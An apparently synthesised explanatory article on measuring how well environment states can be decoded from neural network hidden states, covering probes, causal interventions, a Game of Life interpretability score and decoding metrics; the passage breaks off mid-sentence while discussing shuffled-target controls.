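# Measuring how well environment states can be decoded from a neural network's hidden states

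## What it means to decode an environment state from a hidden state

Environment-state decoding is a technique from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Researchers run a network trained on some environment (a board game, a physics simulator, the streets of a city) and record its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally. They then train a second model, usually a much smaller one, to predict the state of the environment from those numbers. When the predictions are accurate on new cases, researchers commonly report that the network "represents" the environment, and they treat the accuracy as a measure of how interpretable the network's internals are. It is harder to say what the accuracy establishes, and most of the difficulty already appears in an example small enough to work by hand.

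### A walker on a grid

A walker starts in the middle of a five-by-five grid and moves one cell at a time, north, south, east or west, choosing at random among the steps that stay on the grid. A network receives the list of steps so far, but never the walker's position, and has to predict the next step. Position still matters because the next step from the top row is never north, so a network that keeps track of the row can predict better than one that doesn't.

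The *hidden state* is the vector of activations in one layer of the network at a given time step, for example, 64 numbers. The *environment state* is the true condition of the world that the network deals with. Here it is the walker's column and row, which the experimenter knows from having written the program that moves the walker. A *decoder* is a separate model that predicts the environment state from the hidden state. Researchers call a decoder a *probe* when it is small and trained on labelled examples.

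Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, define a probe as a supervised model that finds the best mapping between activations and a set of target features, within limits the researcher sets on the mapping's form. They add that the features come from outside the system. None of the 64 numbers is labelled "row"; the experimenter chose to look for row and column. Another description of the same world, such as distance to the nearest edge, might well get a different score.

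To build the decoder, the experimenter runs the network on some thousands of walks and saves pairs, each a hidden state with the true position at that moment. The simplest decoder is linear:

predicted position = *W h* + *b*

Here *h* is the hidden state, *W* is a table of weights with one row for each coordinate, and *b* is a pair of constants. Each predicted coordinate is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so the decoder has 130 numbers to fit. If the state is a category (empty, black or white), the decoder computes one such sum per category, and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities. A nonlinear decoder has at least one layer of its own between the hidden state and the prediction. This kind of small network is called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). With one such layer of 128 units, the grid decoder would have 8,578 numbers to fit, and it could approximate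 thresholds, products and other combinations that no weighted sum can express.

Research studies follow much the same procedure on a larger scale. In the preprint *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained networks on the board game Othello and on a simulated world of two moving discs. They fitted a linear probe and an MLP with one hidden layer of 128 units, using about 1.2 million pairs of hidden states and environment states. For the discs, the environment state consisted of eight numbers giving each disc's position and velocity.

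The experimenter fits the decoder on some of the pairs, the training data, and tests it on the rest, the held-out data. A *decoding score* is any number that measures how well the decoder's predictions match the true states in the held-out data, such as the share of moments at which it names the right cell. Without the split, a decoder with enough parameters could score well by memorising the pairs.

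It is safer to hold out whole walks for testing, because consecutive moments of one walk have similar hidden states. *Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026), a paper on predicting video of moving blocks, divided its data by video and kept 5% for testing. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which decoded the Othello board from a network trained on lists of moves, divided individual pairs at random in an 80/20 split. This can put moments from the same game in both the training and test sets.

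### Where the practice comes from

According to Ivanova and colleagues, neuroscientists in the early 2000s trained classifiers to predict what a person was looking at from recordings of brain activity, and around 2016 several groups applied the idea to artificial networks. Language researchers were prominent among these groups. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that they tested whether syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length could be predicted from a layer's activations.

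The linear version goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers. At each layer *k*, Alain and Bengio trained a linear classifier, softmax(*W h*ₖ + *b*), to predict the image's class from the activations *h*ₖ. They blocked the probes' gradients from flowing back into the network, so training the probes did not change it. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. Fitting such a classifier is a convex problem, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

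Alain and Bengio started from the fact that each layer computes its activations from the layer before, so it cannot hold more information about the class than that layer did. Formally, this is the data processing inequality: if *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then I(*X*;*Z*) ≤ I(*X*;*Y*), where I is mutual information. A probe that measured information alone should therefore do no better in deeper layers. But they found that in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, probe error fell almost without interruption, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last of sixteen points along the network. Their explanation was that a network's job is to put information into a convenient form. They illustrated this with a photograph of a lion and a raw dump of data in hexadecimal code. The dump contains more information, but a person on the savannah can only make use of the photograph.

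Alain and Bengio also used probes to find faults. They deliberately made a network too deep, with 128 layers and a connection that skipped the first half. It trained successfully, but with probes they found that no useful signal was passing through the skipped half, which the training loss alone would not have revealed. They also found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% along the layers of a small digit classifier before any training. Untrained networks have since become a standard baseline for that reason.

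All these probes predicted the classes that the network was learning to output. Alain and Bengio remarked that probes could predict other labels as well, and an environment state is such a label, because nobody trained the network to output it. Some of the systems studied this way resemble the walker on the grid. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes agents that sense only their own motion and learn to reach a goal, and reports decoding maps of the free space around the agents from their memory. In the preprint *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas studied a network that receives a taxi's origin, destination and turns through Manhattan, and decoded the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations.

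### Four claims that rest on one score

Suppose the grid decoder names the right cell at 95% of held-out moments. People tend to conclude one or more of the following:

- The position is *decodable*: a decoder can recover it from the hidden state.
- The network *computed* the position, as opposed to passing its input along.
- The hidden state stores the position in an *easily read* form.
- The network *uses* the position: its own predictions depend on it.

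Each of these can hold while another fails, or at least goes unproven, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Claiming that a state is decodable requires the least evidence. A decoder of any complexity only has to score clearly higher on held-out data than a guesser could without the hidden state. These loose requirements make the claim weak. In what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina", an object's identity can in principle be recovered from retinal activity, because everything the later visual areas work out about the scene depends on information that came through the retina. Nobody concludes from this that the retina recognises objects.

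In the preprint *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) call decodability weak when the probe works on test cases that resemble the training cases, and strong when the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right answer after the experimenter changes the inputs that the state depends on. Their example is a probe for the height of the object named in a robot arm's instruction. If a red mug was the only target in the training data, the probe may have learned to find red mugs, and testing it with a blue bowl as the target would reveal this. On the grid, the same problem arises if all the walks drift north-east, because the number of steps alone then nearly determines the position.

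A decoder can recover the walker's position from the hidden state even if the network never *computed* it. Suppose a network only copies its input into its hidden state, whose 64 numbers have room for sixteen steps, with four flags per step for the four directions. The walker's column is the starting column, plus the number of steps east, minus the number of steps west. A linear decoder can get this exactly, with a weight of +1 on every "east" flag and −1 on every "west" flag, and the row works the same way. The decoder would score perfectly on walks of up to sixteen steps, but all the arithmetic would happen in the decoder. Barez and colleagues say that such a result shows at most that the property is "computable from" the hidden state, which is a weaker claim than saying it is "encoded in" it.

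The useful evidence here is the gap in performance between a decoder trained on the hidden state and the same decoder trained on the raw input or on the activations of an untrained copy of the network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares probes on a game-playing agent's memory with matching probes on the raw observation. The choice of environment can also help. In Othello, a single move can flip many discs, so the board is generally a nonlinear function of the moves, as *Emergent World Representations* points out. A decoder that only adds up move flags therefore can't generally recover the board, though it can recover the state on the open grid.

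Even in a hard environment, a linear decoder's success can come from the layer's width as well as from learning. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in the preprint *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that if a layer is wide enough and mixes its inputs richly enough, almost any smooth quantity can be read out as a weighted sum of its activations, even when the layer's weights are random. Their argument is about the limit of very many features, so how well it holds at ordinary widths has to be measured case by case.

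Calling the position *easily read* means claiming that a simple decoder can recover it, and the evidence for this is the decoder's score together with its complexity. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same distinctions when reviewing older work, separating whether information is present, whether a linear decoder can extract it, and how complex a decoder is needed. Many researchers insist on linear decoders, arguing that whatever comes next in the network could read the state just as easily. Ivanova and colleagues accept linear decoding as a reasonable proxy for what the next layer can extract, but note that most steps between layers are nonlinear, so a linear decoder may underestimate it.

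A more informative design uses decoders of different sizes on the same activations. In the preprint *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) applied two decoders to a model that predicts what a moving camera will show and tracks sliding blocks on an internal map. One decoder applies a linear map of 1,282 parameters to each cell of the internal map separately. The other is a convolutional network that takes in the whole internal map and has 7.06 million parameters for each colour of block, compared with 12.8 million in the entire model under study. If the large decoder detects a block that the small one misses, it may be doing some of the computation needed to infer the block's presence, rather than just reading it from the activations. Control tasks also help check for this problem by using random labels, which a decoder can predict only by memorising them.

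A probe may be able to decode the position from a hidden state even if the network doesn't use it, because a hidden state can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a philosophical treatment, records the objection that correlations are easy to find. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place this objection within Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, which separates observing that two things go together from finding out what happens to one when someone changes the other. A probe's accuracy, however high, is an observation of the first kind. Their running example is a language model that refuses certain requests. An accurate probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the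 layer computes it, or even that the model represents it there.

Testing whether the network uses the decoded state therefore requires an intervention. The experimenter edits the hidden state so that the decoder places the walker in the top row, runs the rest of the network, and checks whether it stops predicting north. If the prediction changes as it should, the edited part of the hidden state influences the output. If nothing changes, Brodjian and colleagues observe, the experiment shows only that this decoder can't be used to control the network, and another way of setting the state might still work.

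### Why people want the number

One reason to decode states from activations is that a network's behaviour can mislead too. The Manhattan network produced legal turns 99% of the time, yet when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its outputs in 2024, the result looked nothing like Manhattan, and they concluded that the network had not recovered the map. Beckmann and colleagues decoded 99.6% of intersections from the activations of one such network, with at least 90% accuracy on held-out data. They argue that the network has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position on it. Researchers could not have distinguished this fault from a bad map using outputs alone.

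Researchers also commonly use decoding scores to compare layers, architectures or training methods. Alain and Bengio compared layers. *Flow Equivariant World Models* used probes for block position to compare its own architecture with two competing video models. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) compared training methods on a Rubik's cube, with one linear decoder for each coloured square, and reported that training a network explicitly to model the cube made the cube's state easier to decode. Comparing scores avoids some of the doubts about what a score means in absolute terms, because the same decoder is used on both sides. But an architecture will still score higher if it simply keeps a copy of its input that is easier to decode.

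Another reason to decode environment states is to check what an agent is keeping track of. *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination* (Wichers, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent in a maze choosing between left and right. The agent's hidden state may contain a prediction of what the maze will look like after a left turn, and seeing that prediction would help a person judge whether the decision is safe and made for the right reasons. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries something similar with the language model GPT-OSS-20B. It decodes the positions of the agent, the goal and the walls of a grid from the model's activations, cell by cell, and combines the results into what it calls a cognitive map. The model is given the whole grid in that task, so even an accurate map could be largely copied input.

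Whether the network must use the decoded quantity depends on the purpose of the decoding. Bhardwaj and colleagues decode a robot's progress through its task and raise an alarm when the decoded progress stalls. The alarm only requires decoding to stay accurate in the conditions where the robot works, even if the robot's controller doesn't use the quantity. In the maze, however, a decoded picture of the corridor on the left explains the agent's turn only if the agent would have turned differently had the picture been different. We can't determine that from a held-out score, however good it is.

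## A metric for decoded Game of Life boards

Wichers and colleagues used the maze only as a motivating example. In a short paper presented at a workshop of ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference, they ran their experiments on Conway's Game of Life, where the experimenter can calculate every intermediate state and compare it with the decoded one. They also proposed a score for how well the two match. Its best values are close to 1, and they concluded that hidden states can be "highly interpretable" on a simple task. The score has few components, so it is a useful example of how such measures are built.

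### Predicting a board three steps ahead

The Game of Life runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. All cells update at once, and what happens to a cell depends on how many of its eight neighbours are alive:

- With exactly three living neighbours, the cell is alive at the next step, whatever it was before.
- With exactly two, it stays as it is.
- With any other number, it is dead at the next step.

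Three living cells in a row, for example, turn into a column of three. The middle cell has two living neighbours and survives, the end cells have one each and die, and the empty cells just above and below the middle have three each and come alive. A step later the column turns back into a row.

Wichers and colleagues trained a network to take a starting board and output the board some steps later. With three steps there are four boards, *s*₁ to *s*₄, and the network receives only *s*₁ as input and only *s*₄ as a target. An encoder *E* turns *s*₁ into a hidden state, a recurrent layer *R* updates that state three times with the same weights, and a decoder *D* turns the last hidden state into a picture of a board. All three parts are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position on the grid. *D* is the network's own output stage, not a probe.

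Training pushes *D*(*R*(*R*(*R*(*E*(*s*₁))))) towards *s*₄. A single cell of *s*₄ depends on a 7×7 block of *s*₁, which has too many possible patterns to memorise, so the easiest method is probably to apply the rules three times. If the network does that, the hidden state should contain *s*₂ after one application of *R* and *s*₃ after two. To check, Wichers and colleagues fed those two hidden states into *D* after training and compared the resulting pictures with the true boards.

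The main loss trains *D* only on the last hidden state, so *D* may not be able to read the intermediate ones. Wichers and colleagues therefore added an autoencoder loss, which trains the encoder and decoder to reproduce the starting board without *R*, so that *D*(*E*(*s*₁)) is close to *s*₁. They averaged this with the main loss. *D* then has to work on the hidden states before the first application of *R* and after the last, and the hope is that the hidden states in between use the same format. This is reasonable because every application of *R* uses the same weights. Three applications must add up to three steps of Life, and the most obvious *R* that does this computes one step in the format that *E* and *D* share. But the two losses don't force the network to learn that solution.

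They also trained the decoder with a method borrowed from generative adversarial networks (GANs). They kept the trained encoder and recurrent layer fixed and trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish real Life boards from the decoder's pictures. At the same time, they trained the decoder to produce pictures that the discriminator would classify as real, while keeping the two earlier losses. They point out that this rewards the decoder for pictures that look like Life boards, even if they show the wrong board.

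### The score, worked by hand

The decoder's pixels can take values between dead (0) and alive (1), so the first step is to round each one at a threshold of 0.5. The next is to compare every decoded board *h*ᵢ with every true intermediate board *s*ⱼ. Two boards match if at least 95% of their pixels are equal. On a 16×16 board, for instance, up to 12 of the 256 cells could be wrong. The first decoded board to match a given true board earns 1 point, and any further decoded board that matches the same one earns 0.5. The score for a sequence is

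score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *f*(*h*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) / min(*n*, *m* − 2)

where *f* is the number of points for a pair, *n* is the number of decoded hidden states and *m* is the number of boards in the sequence. The 2 comes off because the first and last boards don't count: the network trained on both of them. For the same reason the hidden states before the first application of *R* and after the last stay out of *n*. Wichers and colleagues averaged the score over 10,000 sequences for each trained network, and they give four examples:

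| Life steps | Network steps | Decoded boards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | One matches *s*₃, the other matches nothing | 1 / 2 = 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | Both match the same true board | (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75 |
| 2 | 3 | One matches *s*₂, the other matches the final board, which doesn't count | 1 / 1 = 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | Both match *s*₂ | (1 + 0.5) / 1 = 1.5 |

In the last row the score exceeds 1 because there are two decoded boards but only one true intermediate board, so half points are added to a full score. If a network took ten steps to cover two steps of Life, it would have nine decoded boards, and the maximum would be 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5. The score is therefore not a proportion, and two scores are comparable only if they come from the same step counts.

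The equation also adds points over all pairs of decoded and true boards, so one decoded board can match two true boards if those two are similar, as they are when little on the board is moving. Suppose *s*₂ and *s*₃ are 97% equal and both decoded boards are perfect copies of *s*₂. The sum is 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3 and the score is 1.5, even though the network and Life took the same number of steps. Under the paper's verbal description, which counts the decoded boards that match any true board, the score could be at most 1 here. It is unclear from the paper which version produced its results.

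### What the networks scored

Networks with three steps, both losses, and shared weights had a mean score of 0.99 over 42 training runs. The mean was 1.00 with two steps (6 runs) and 0.93 with four (33 runs). The table compares the three-step result with the variants and lists separate scores for the ordinary and adversarial decoders where the paper gives them.

| Life / network steps | Autoencoder loss | Shared weights | Ordinary decoder | Adversarial decoder | Better of the two, per run |
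|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 3 | yes | yes | – | – | 0.99 (42 runs) |
| 3 / 3 | no | yes | 0.44 (10 runs) | 0.43 (10 runs) | 0.56 (22 runs) |
| 3 / 3 | yes | no | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.40 (20 runs) |
| 2 / 3 | yes | yes | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 (16 runs) |
| 3 / 2 | yes | yes | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.74 (22 runs) |

Without shared weights, the score drops to 0.40. This makes sense because three different layers can divide the work in any way that produces the correct final result, and nothing favors a complete board after each layer.

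Unequal step counts are harder for a related reason. If two applications of *R* must cover three steps of Life, each has to cover a step and a half, but Life has no boards at half steps. Even so, the better decoder's output matched one of the true intermediate boards often enough to score 0.74. The 0.73 in the row above is a weaker result because the maximum there is 1.5.

Smaller design choices also affected the score. Using one layer instead of three in the encoder and decoder raised it by 0.14, and using 20 channels in the convolutional layers instead of more raised it by 0.09.

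Wichers and colleagues also followed 15 three-step networks through training and recorded when each decoded board reached 98% agreement with the true one. On average, *s*₂ reached that level 5,533 training steps before *s*₄, and *s*₃ reached it 2,773 steps before *s*₄. They think the network learns the intermediate boards first because it needs them for the final one. An imperfect *R* would produce the same order, since its errors compound with each application and so affect *s*₂ least. That explanation also assumes that *R* carries out something like a step of Life, so I would count the ordering as evidence for step-by-step computation either way.

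### What the extra losses contribute

There is less reason to suspect that this decoder computes the answer itself than there is with an ordinary probe, because it was never trained on hidden states paired with the true intermediate board. If it still outputs *s*₂, that is most likely because the hidden state encodes *s*₂ in the same format the network uses for *s*₁ and *s*₄.

The autoencoder loss encourages networks to store boards in the decoder's format. Networks trained with it scored 0.99, compared with 0.56 for those trained without it. Wichers and colleagues included only networks that predicted the final board with at least 99% accuracy, so both groups had learned the task about equally well. The lower-scoring networks may have computed the intermediate boards just as faithfully but stored them in a form that *D* couldn't read, or they may have found some other route to *s*₄. The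 score can't distinguish these possibilities because it only measures whether intermediate hidden states are in the decoder's format, which is partly a result of training. The 0.99 is a success for someone who wants to build a more readable network, but it doesn't measure what networks do when they haven't been trained to be readable.

Unchanged performance is weak evidence that such a loss leaves the hidden states unchanged, because a network can play equally well with its hidden states in a quite different format, as the two groups of Life networks suggest. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder together with MuZero, a game-playing system that plans by predicting its own future hidden states. The decoder's targets were the true future observations, for up to five steps. The resulting players were slightly stronger in Go and Gomoku than players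 trained without the decoder (rated about 1,089 and 1,049 respectively, against a baseline of 1,000), and results on three Atari games were mixed. Guei and colleagues concluded that the decoder did not significantly affect play, but it may still have changed the format of the hidden states.

One remedy is to train the decoder only after the network is finished. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), an October preprint on robot control, describes a convolutional decoder fitted to a frozen model, so training the decoder could not alter the model's hidden states. In a block-lifting task, the decoded images still sometimes omitted irrelevant blocks or showed them in the wrong place. The paper attributes the misplaced blocks to the decoder hallucinating, or drawing something the hidden state didn't contain.

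### Decoders that learn to look realistic

The adversarial decoder of Wichers and colleagues can't reshape the hidden states either, since it trains with the rest of the network fixed. But it is more likely to hallucinate, because it is trained partly to make its output look realistic. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018) describes this danger for networks that convert one type of medical scan into another. When the loss rewards output for resembling a target set of images in which tumours are over- or under-represented, the network can add or remove tumours to match.

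A decoder can produce unrealistic boards with high confidence. themantralab's *Game of Life autoencoder* (2026), a model released by a single developer without peer review, reconstructs real Life boards almost exactly. When the developer fed artificial hidden states to its decoder, which had no adversarial training, it produced boards with about 6.7 times the normal density of living cells, at a reported maximum probability of 1.000.

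This matters little for the Life scores on a busy board. A picture that merely looks like Life will not agree with one particular board on 95% of its pixels, so most of the information in a matching picture must have come from the hidden state. The decoder could, however, finish computing the board itself. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) hand-designed a three-layer convolutional network with 25 weights that computes a step of Life perfectly. A decoder of that depth could therefore produce a realistic board from a hidden state that holds only a partly computed board, or even the previous board.

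This matters most for the networks that cover three Life steps in two of their own, where adversarial training raised the score from 0.15 to 0.71. The gain might mean that the board was present in a slightly different format, which the decoder learned to translate, or that the decoder computed the last half-step itself. Running the same adversarial training on a network whose recurrent layer has random weights would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper has no untrained-network baseline. Single-layer decoders worked better than deeper ones, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. One convolutional layer followed by a threshold cannot turn a raw board into its successor, because a weighted sum can't be high for two or three living neighbours and low for both one and four.

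### Which runs and which decoder

For each run, Wichers and colleagues scored both decoders and reported the higher score in their main results. That choice requires the true intermediate boards, so those boards influence the reported number even though no decoder trained on them as targets. The paper also reports each decoder's average for some configurations, which shows how much this selection matters. With two Life steps and three network steps, the decoders average 0.58 and 0.65, and picking the better one in each run raises the average to 0.73. With three Life steps and two network steps, picking the better one adds only 0.03 to the adversarial decoder's average. The paper doesn't give separate scores for the best configuration, which scored 0.99, so readers can't tell how the ordinary decoder did there. A score that close to the maximum leaves little room for selection to inflate it,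 but it could still depend on adversarial training.

The 99% accuracy filter is easier to defend, because there is no particular reason to expect a network that can't predict the final board to contain the earlier ones. But it restricts the claim to networks that learned the task, which may be a minority. Springer and Kenyon found that only 3 of 64 networks of the minimum size learned even a single step of Life. For three or more steps, they didn't reach a reliable success rate even with 24 times the minimum number of filters. Much of that difficulty comes from the activation function. In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) replaced the usual one with a quadratic whose coefficients the network learns, and all 128 of their minimum-size networks learned the single step. So depending on the architecture, a 99% accuracy filter could remove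 anywhere from a negligible share of runs to nearly all of them. Wichers and colleagues report how many runs passed but not how many they started.

### Blank boards and copied boards

Their paper also doesn't compare the scores with a trivial baseline, such as a decoder that always outputs an empty board. Some of Springer and Kenyon's networks failed in this way and ended up predicting that every cell would be dead, whatever the input.

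An empty board matches the true board on about 73% of cells one step after a random start in which each cell is alive with probability one half. A cell's eight neighbours have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely arrangements. In 56 of these, exactly three neighbours are alive, so the cell will be alive at the next step. In another 28, exactly two are alive, so the cell will be alive only if it is alive now. That is true half the time, which adds 14. The chance that a cell is alive at the next step is therefore (56 + 14)/256 = 70/256, or about 27%.

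Another candidate is a decoder that copies the starting board. A living cell stays alive in 84 of the 256 arrangements of its neighbors, and a dead cell stays dead in 200. On half-full boards, the average agreement is therefore (84 + 200)/512, or 55%, which is lower than that of a decoder that always draws an empty board.

Neither gets near 95%, so both would almost always score 0 on boards like these, which is a point in the metric's favour. But the 5% error rate that the metric tolerates should be compared with the blank board's 27%, not with the 50% expected from coin flips. A matching board has about four fifths fewer errors than a blank one.

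The threshold offers much less protection on emptier boards. If each cell starts alive with probability *d*, the same counting shows that a cell has a 28*d*³(1 − *d*)⁵(3 − *d*) chance of being alive one step later. This chance is below 5% when *d* is under about 0.10 or over about 0.70, because cells die of crowding as well as isolation. In those ranges, a blank board will typically pass as a match. Springer and Kenyon drew *d* uniformly between 0 and 1 for their main experiments. A decoder that always outputs a blank board would match about 40% of boards generated this way after one step.

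Wichers and colleagues give no density for their random boards. They note in a footnote that they sometimes ran the rules of Life first to get interesting patterns, and Life boards lose live cells as they run. In *Density decay and growth of correlations in the Game of Life* (2018), Cornu and Hilhorst simulated boards that started 30% full and settled, often after thousands of steps, with 2.87% of cells alive. A blank board matches a settled board on 97% of pixels and passes the test. Copying also does well on settled boards, because most of the surviving objects either stand still or alternate between two shapes. On themantralab's boards, a forecast of "no change" beat a learned predictor of the next hidden state at every distance tested. There is no reason to think that Wichers and colleagues ran their starting boards for nearly that long, and I doubt that blank boards explain the 0.99.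 But scoring both baselines on the same 10,000 sequences would take only a few lines of code.

*Visualizing neural network planning* (Wichers, 2024), an earlier version of the work posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 9 May, used a measure without this weakness, the correlation between decoded and true boards. A blank board gets no credit because it has no variation to correlate. Copying a half-full starting board would score about 0.12 for the first step. The average correlations reported for seven combinations of step counts, with three to nine runs each, ranged from 0.73 to 0.93.

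The task was also harder. The network had to output only the number of living cells on the final board, so it was never trained to produce the board itself, and the decoder was trained on the starting board and to make its output look realistic. I think being able to decode the later boards at all is better evidence than the 0.99, although the adversarial training raises the same doubts here as before.

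### The same idea on chess

The forum post also describes a test on a pretrained AlphaZero-type chess network that had not been trained to be readable. Wichers left its weights unchanged and trained a decoder to draw the current position from the first layer's output, and the position after the network's chosen move from the last layer before the outputs. He then applied the decoder to the layers in between, hoping to see positions that the network was considering.

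It mostly drew the current position with pieces added or removed, seemingly at random. In one example, a rook vanished and a queen appeared. Some layers decoded to legal queen moves, but not consistently, and adversarial training made no noticeable difference. The later paper reports in one sentence that the idea did not work on chess.

Several things changed at once between Life and chess, so the failure has no single explanation. The chess network had no autoencoder loss to keep its intermediate layers in a common format, and its layers didn't share weights. Even in Life, removing either the autoencoder loss or weight sharing cut the score to about half or less. It is also unclear what the method should have decoded from the chess network. A Life network has to get from *s*₁ to *s*₄ somehow, but a chess network may choose good moves without considering future positions. Wichers left open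 whether the network wasn't searching or the method had missed the search. He suspected that networks plan in more abstract terms than whole boards, much as a person might think of attacking on the king's side without picturing every piece.

Later work on another chess network suggests that the method could easily have missed it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports that Leela Chess Zero represents future moves internally, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on them. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis with linear probes that predict the destination squares of later moves. The probes were less accurate for more distant moves, but even for the seventh move they were more accurate than the same probes on a random network. In Leela, information about a future move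 seems to be stored at the square where the piece will land. A decoder that can only draw complete positions can't display this information on its own, because it would have to fill in the other 63 squares, most likely from the current board.

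## Turning decoded states into a score

Wichers and colleagues designed their score for one experiment. Most studies instead report a standard metric such as accuracy. The same decoder, making the same mistakes, can score 98% or 27% depending on the metric.

### States that fall into categories

*Accuracy* is the share of predictions that are correct. For board games, researchers usually average it over squares as well as positions. A decoder with 98% accuracy on a board of 64 squares makes 64 × 0.02 = 1.28 mistakes per board on average. *Whole-state match*, a stricter measure, is the share of positions in which the decoder gets every square right. For the same decoder, that share is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%, if mistakes on different squares are independent.

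In practice, mistakes tend to occur together. An Othello decoder that misses a capture gets several discs in a line wrong at once, so its mistakes fall on fewer boards and more boards have no mistakes. An average accuracy of 98% per square is compatible with any whole-state match from 0% (every board has at least one mistake) to 98% (2% of boards are wrong on every square and the rest have no mistakes), so whole-state match has to be measured directly by counting the boards that are entirely correct.

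Small differences in accuracy near 100% can also matter more than they seem to. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, a preprint on the Othello network from *Emergent World Representations*, fitted two decoders to the same layer. An ordinary linear decoder got 99.37% of squares right, and a compact one with 58% as many parameters got 99.20%. If mistakes on different squares were independent, the linear decoder would get all 64 squares right on 67% of boards, and the compact one on 60%.

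High accuracy is also easy to get when one category dominates. After ten moves of Othello, 14 squares hold a disc and 50 are empty, so a decoder that calls every square empty is right 78% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the accuracy for each category. This decoder gets 100% for empty squares and 0% for each colour of disc, so its balanced accuracy is 33%, no better than random guessing. But a rare category counts as much as a common one, so a few unusual positions can change the score a lot.

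Another correction is to rescale ordinary accuracy. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, uses a measure called *recovery*:

recovery = (acc − maj) / (1 − maj)

Here acc is the decoder's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. Recovery is 0 for a decoder that does no better than this guess and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose the accuracy is 0.80. If the most common state occurs 53% of the time, recovery is 0.27 / 0.47 = 0.57. If it occurs 75% of the time, recovery is only 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20.

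The same rescaling works for balanced accuracy, with 1 divided by the number of categories in place of maj. Allchin decoded hidden counters from Qwen2.5-3B, a language model, before training it on the task. Balanced accuracy was 0.75 for a counter with two states and 0.61 for one with five. After rescaling, the scores are 0.50 and 0.51, so the two-state counter had higher balanced accuracy only because it had fewer possible wrong answers.

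Recovery becomes unstable when one state is very common. If maj is 0.98, a single percentage point of accuracy covers half of the scale.

For a rare yes-or-no property, such as a knight on f3, researchers often use the *F1 score*. It combines precision (the share of the decoder's "yes" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

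F1 doesn't count correct "no" predictions, so a decoder that never predicts "yes" gets no credit for being right on most boards. If the property holds in a share *p* of positions, a decoder that always predicts "yes" has a precision of *p*, a recall of 1, and an F1 of 2*p* / (1 + *p*). That F1 is about 0.10 for a property that holds 5% of the time and 0.67 for one that holds half the time. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore far better than always predicting "yes" for the first property, but worse for the second.

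### Positions, angles and speeds

When the state is a continuous quantity, the decoder is almost never exactly right, so the score has to measure how far off it is. *Mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average distance between the predicted value *ŝ* and the true value *s*:

MAE = (1/*N*) Σ |*s*ᵢ − *ŝ*ᵢ|

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, a preprint on agents that control simple simulated machines, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) report the decoding error in physical units such as centimetres and degrees, so that a reader can judge whether the decoder is good enough for a particular purpose. For angles, they decode the sine and cosine, convert them back into an angle, and measure the error the short way round the circle, because 359° and 1° are only 2° apart.

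But an error of 2 cm can't be compared with an error of 2 degrees per second. For comparisons like that, researchers usually turn to *R²*, which has no unit:

R² = 1 − Σ (*s*ᵢ − *ŝ*ᵢ)² / Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)²

where *s̄* is the average true value in the test data. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a decoder that always predicts the average. It can be negative, and some studies cut negative values off at zero, which makes a terrible decoder look merely uninformative.

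R² depends on how much the state varies as well as on the decoder's error. Suppose a decoder estimates the angle of a pole with a root-mean-square error of 5°. If the pole swings freely and its angle has a standard deviation of 50°, R² is 1 − 5²/50² = 0.99. If a skilled controller keeps the pole nearly upright, with a standard deviation of 10°, R² drops to 0.75 even though the decoder's error is still 5°.

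Combining several quantities into one R² can also make the score depend on their units. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use R² to compare predicted hidden states with actual ones, and they weight each coordinate by its variance, which is reasonable for the coordinates of one hidden state. If a physical state were scored this way, a position in millimetres would dominate the score because its variance is a million times that of the same position in metres.

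A *shuffled-target control* gives continuous quantities a counterpart to the majority-class correction. The experimenter randomly reassigns the true values among the training examples and trains a decoder on the result. Since the inputs no longer tell it anything about the targets, it can learn little more than their average. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider report each error as a percentage of the control's:

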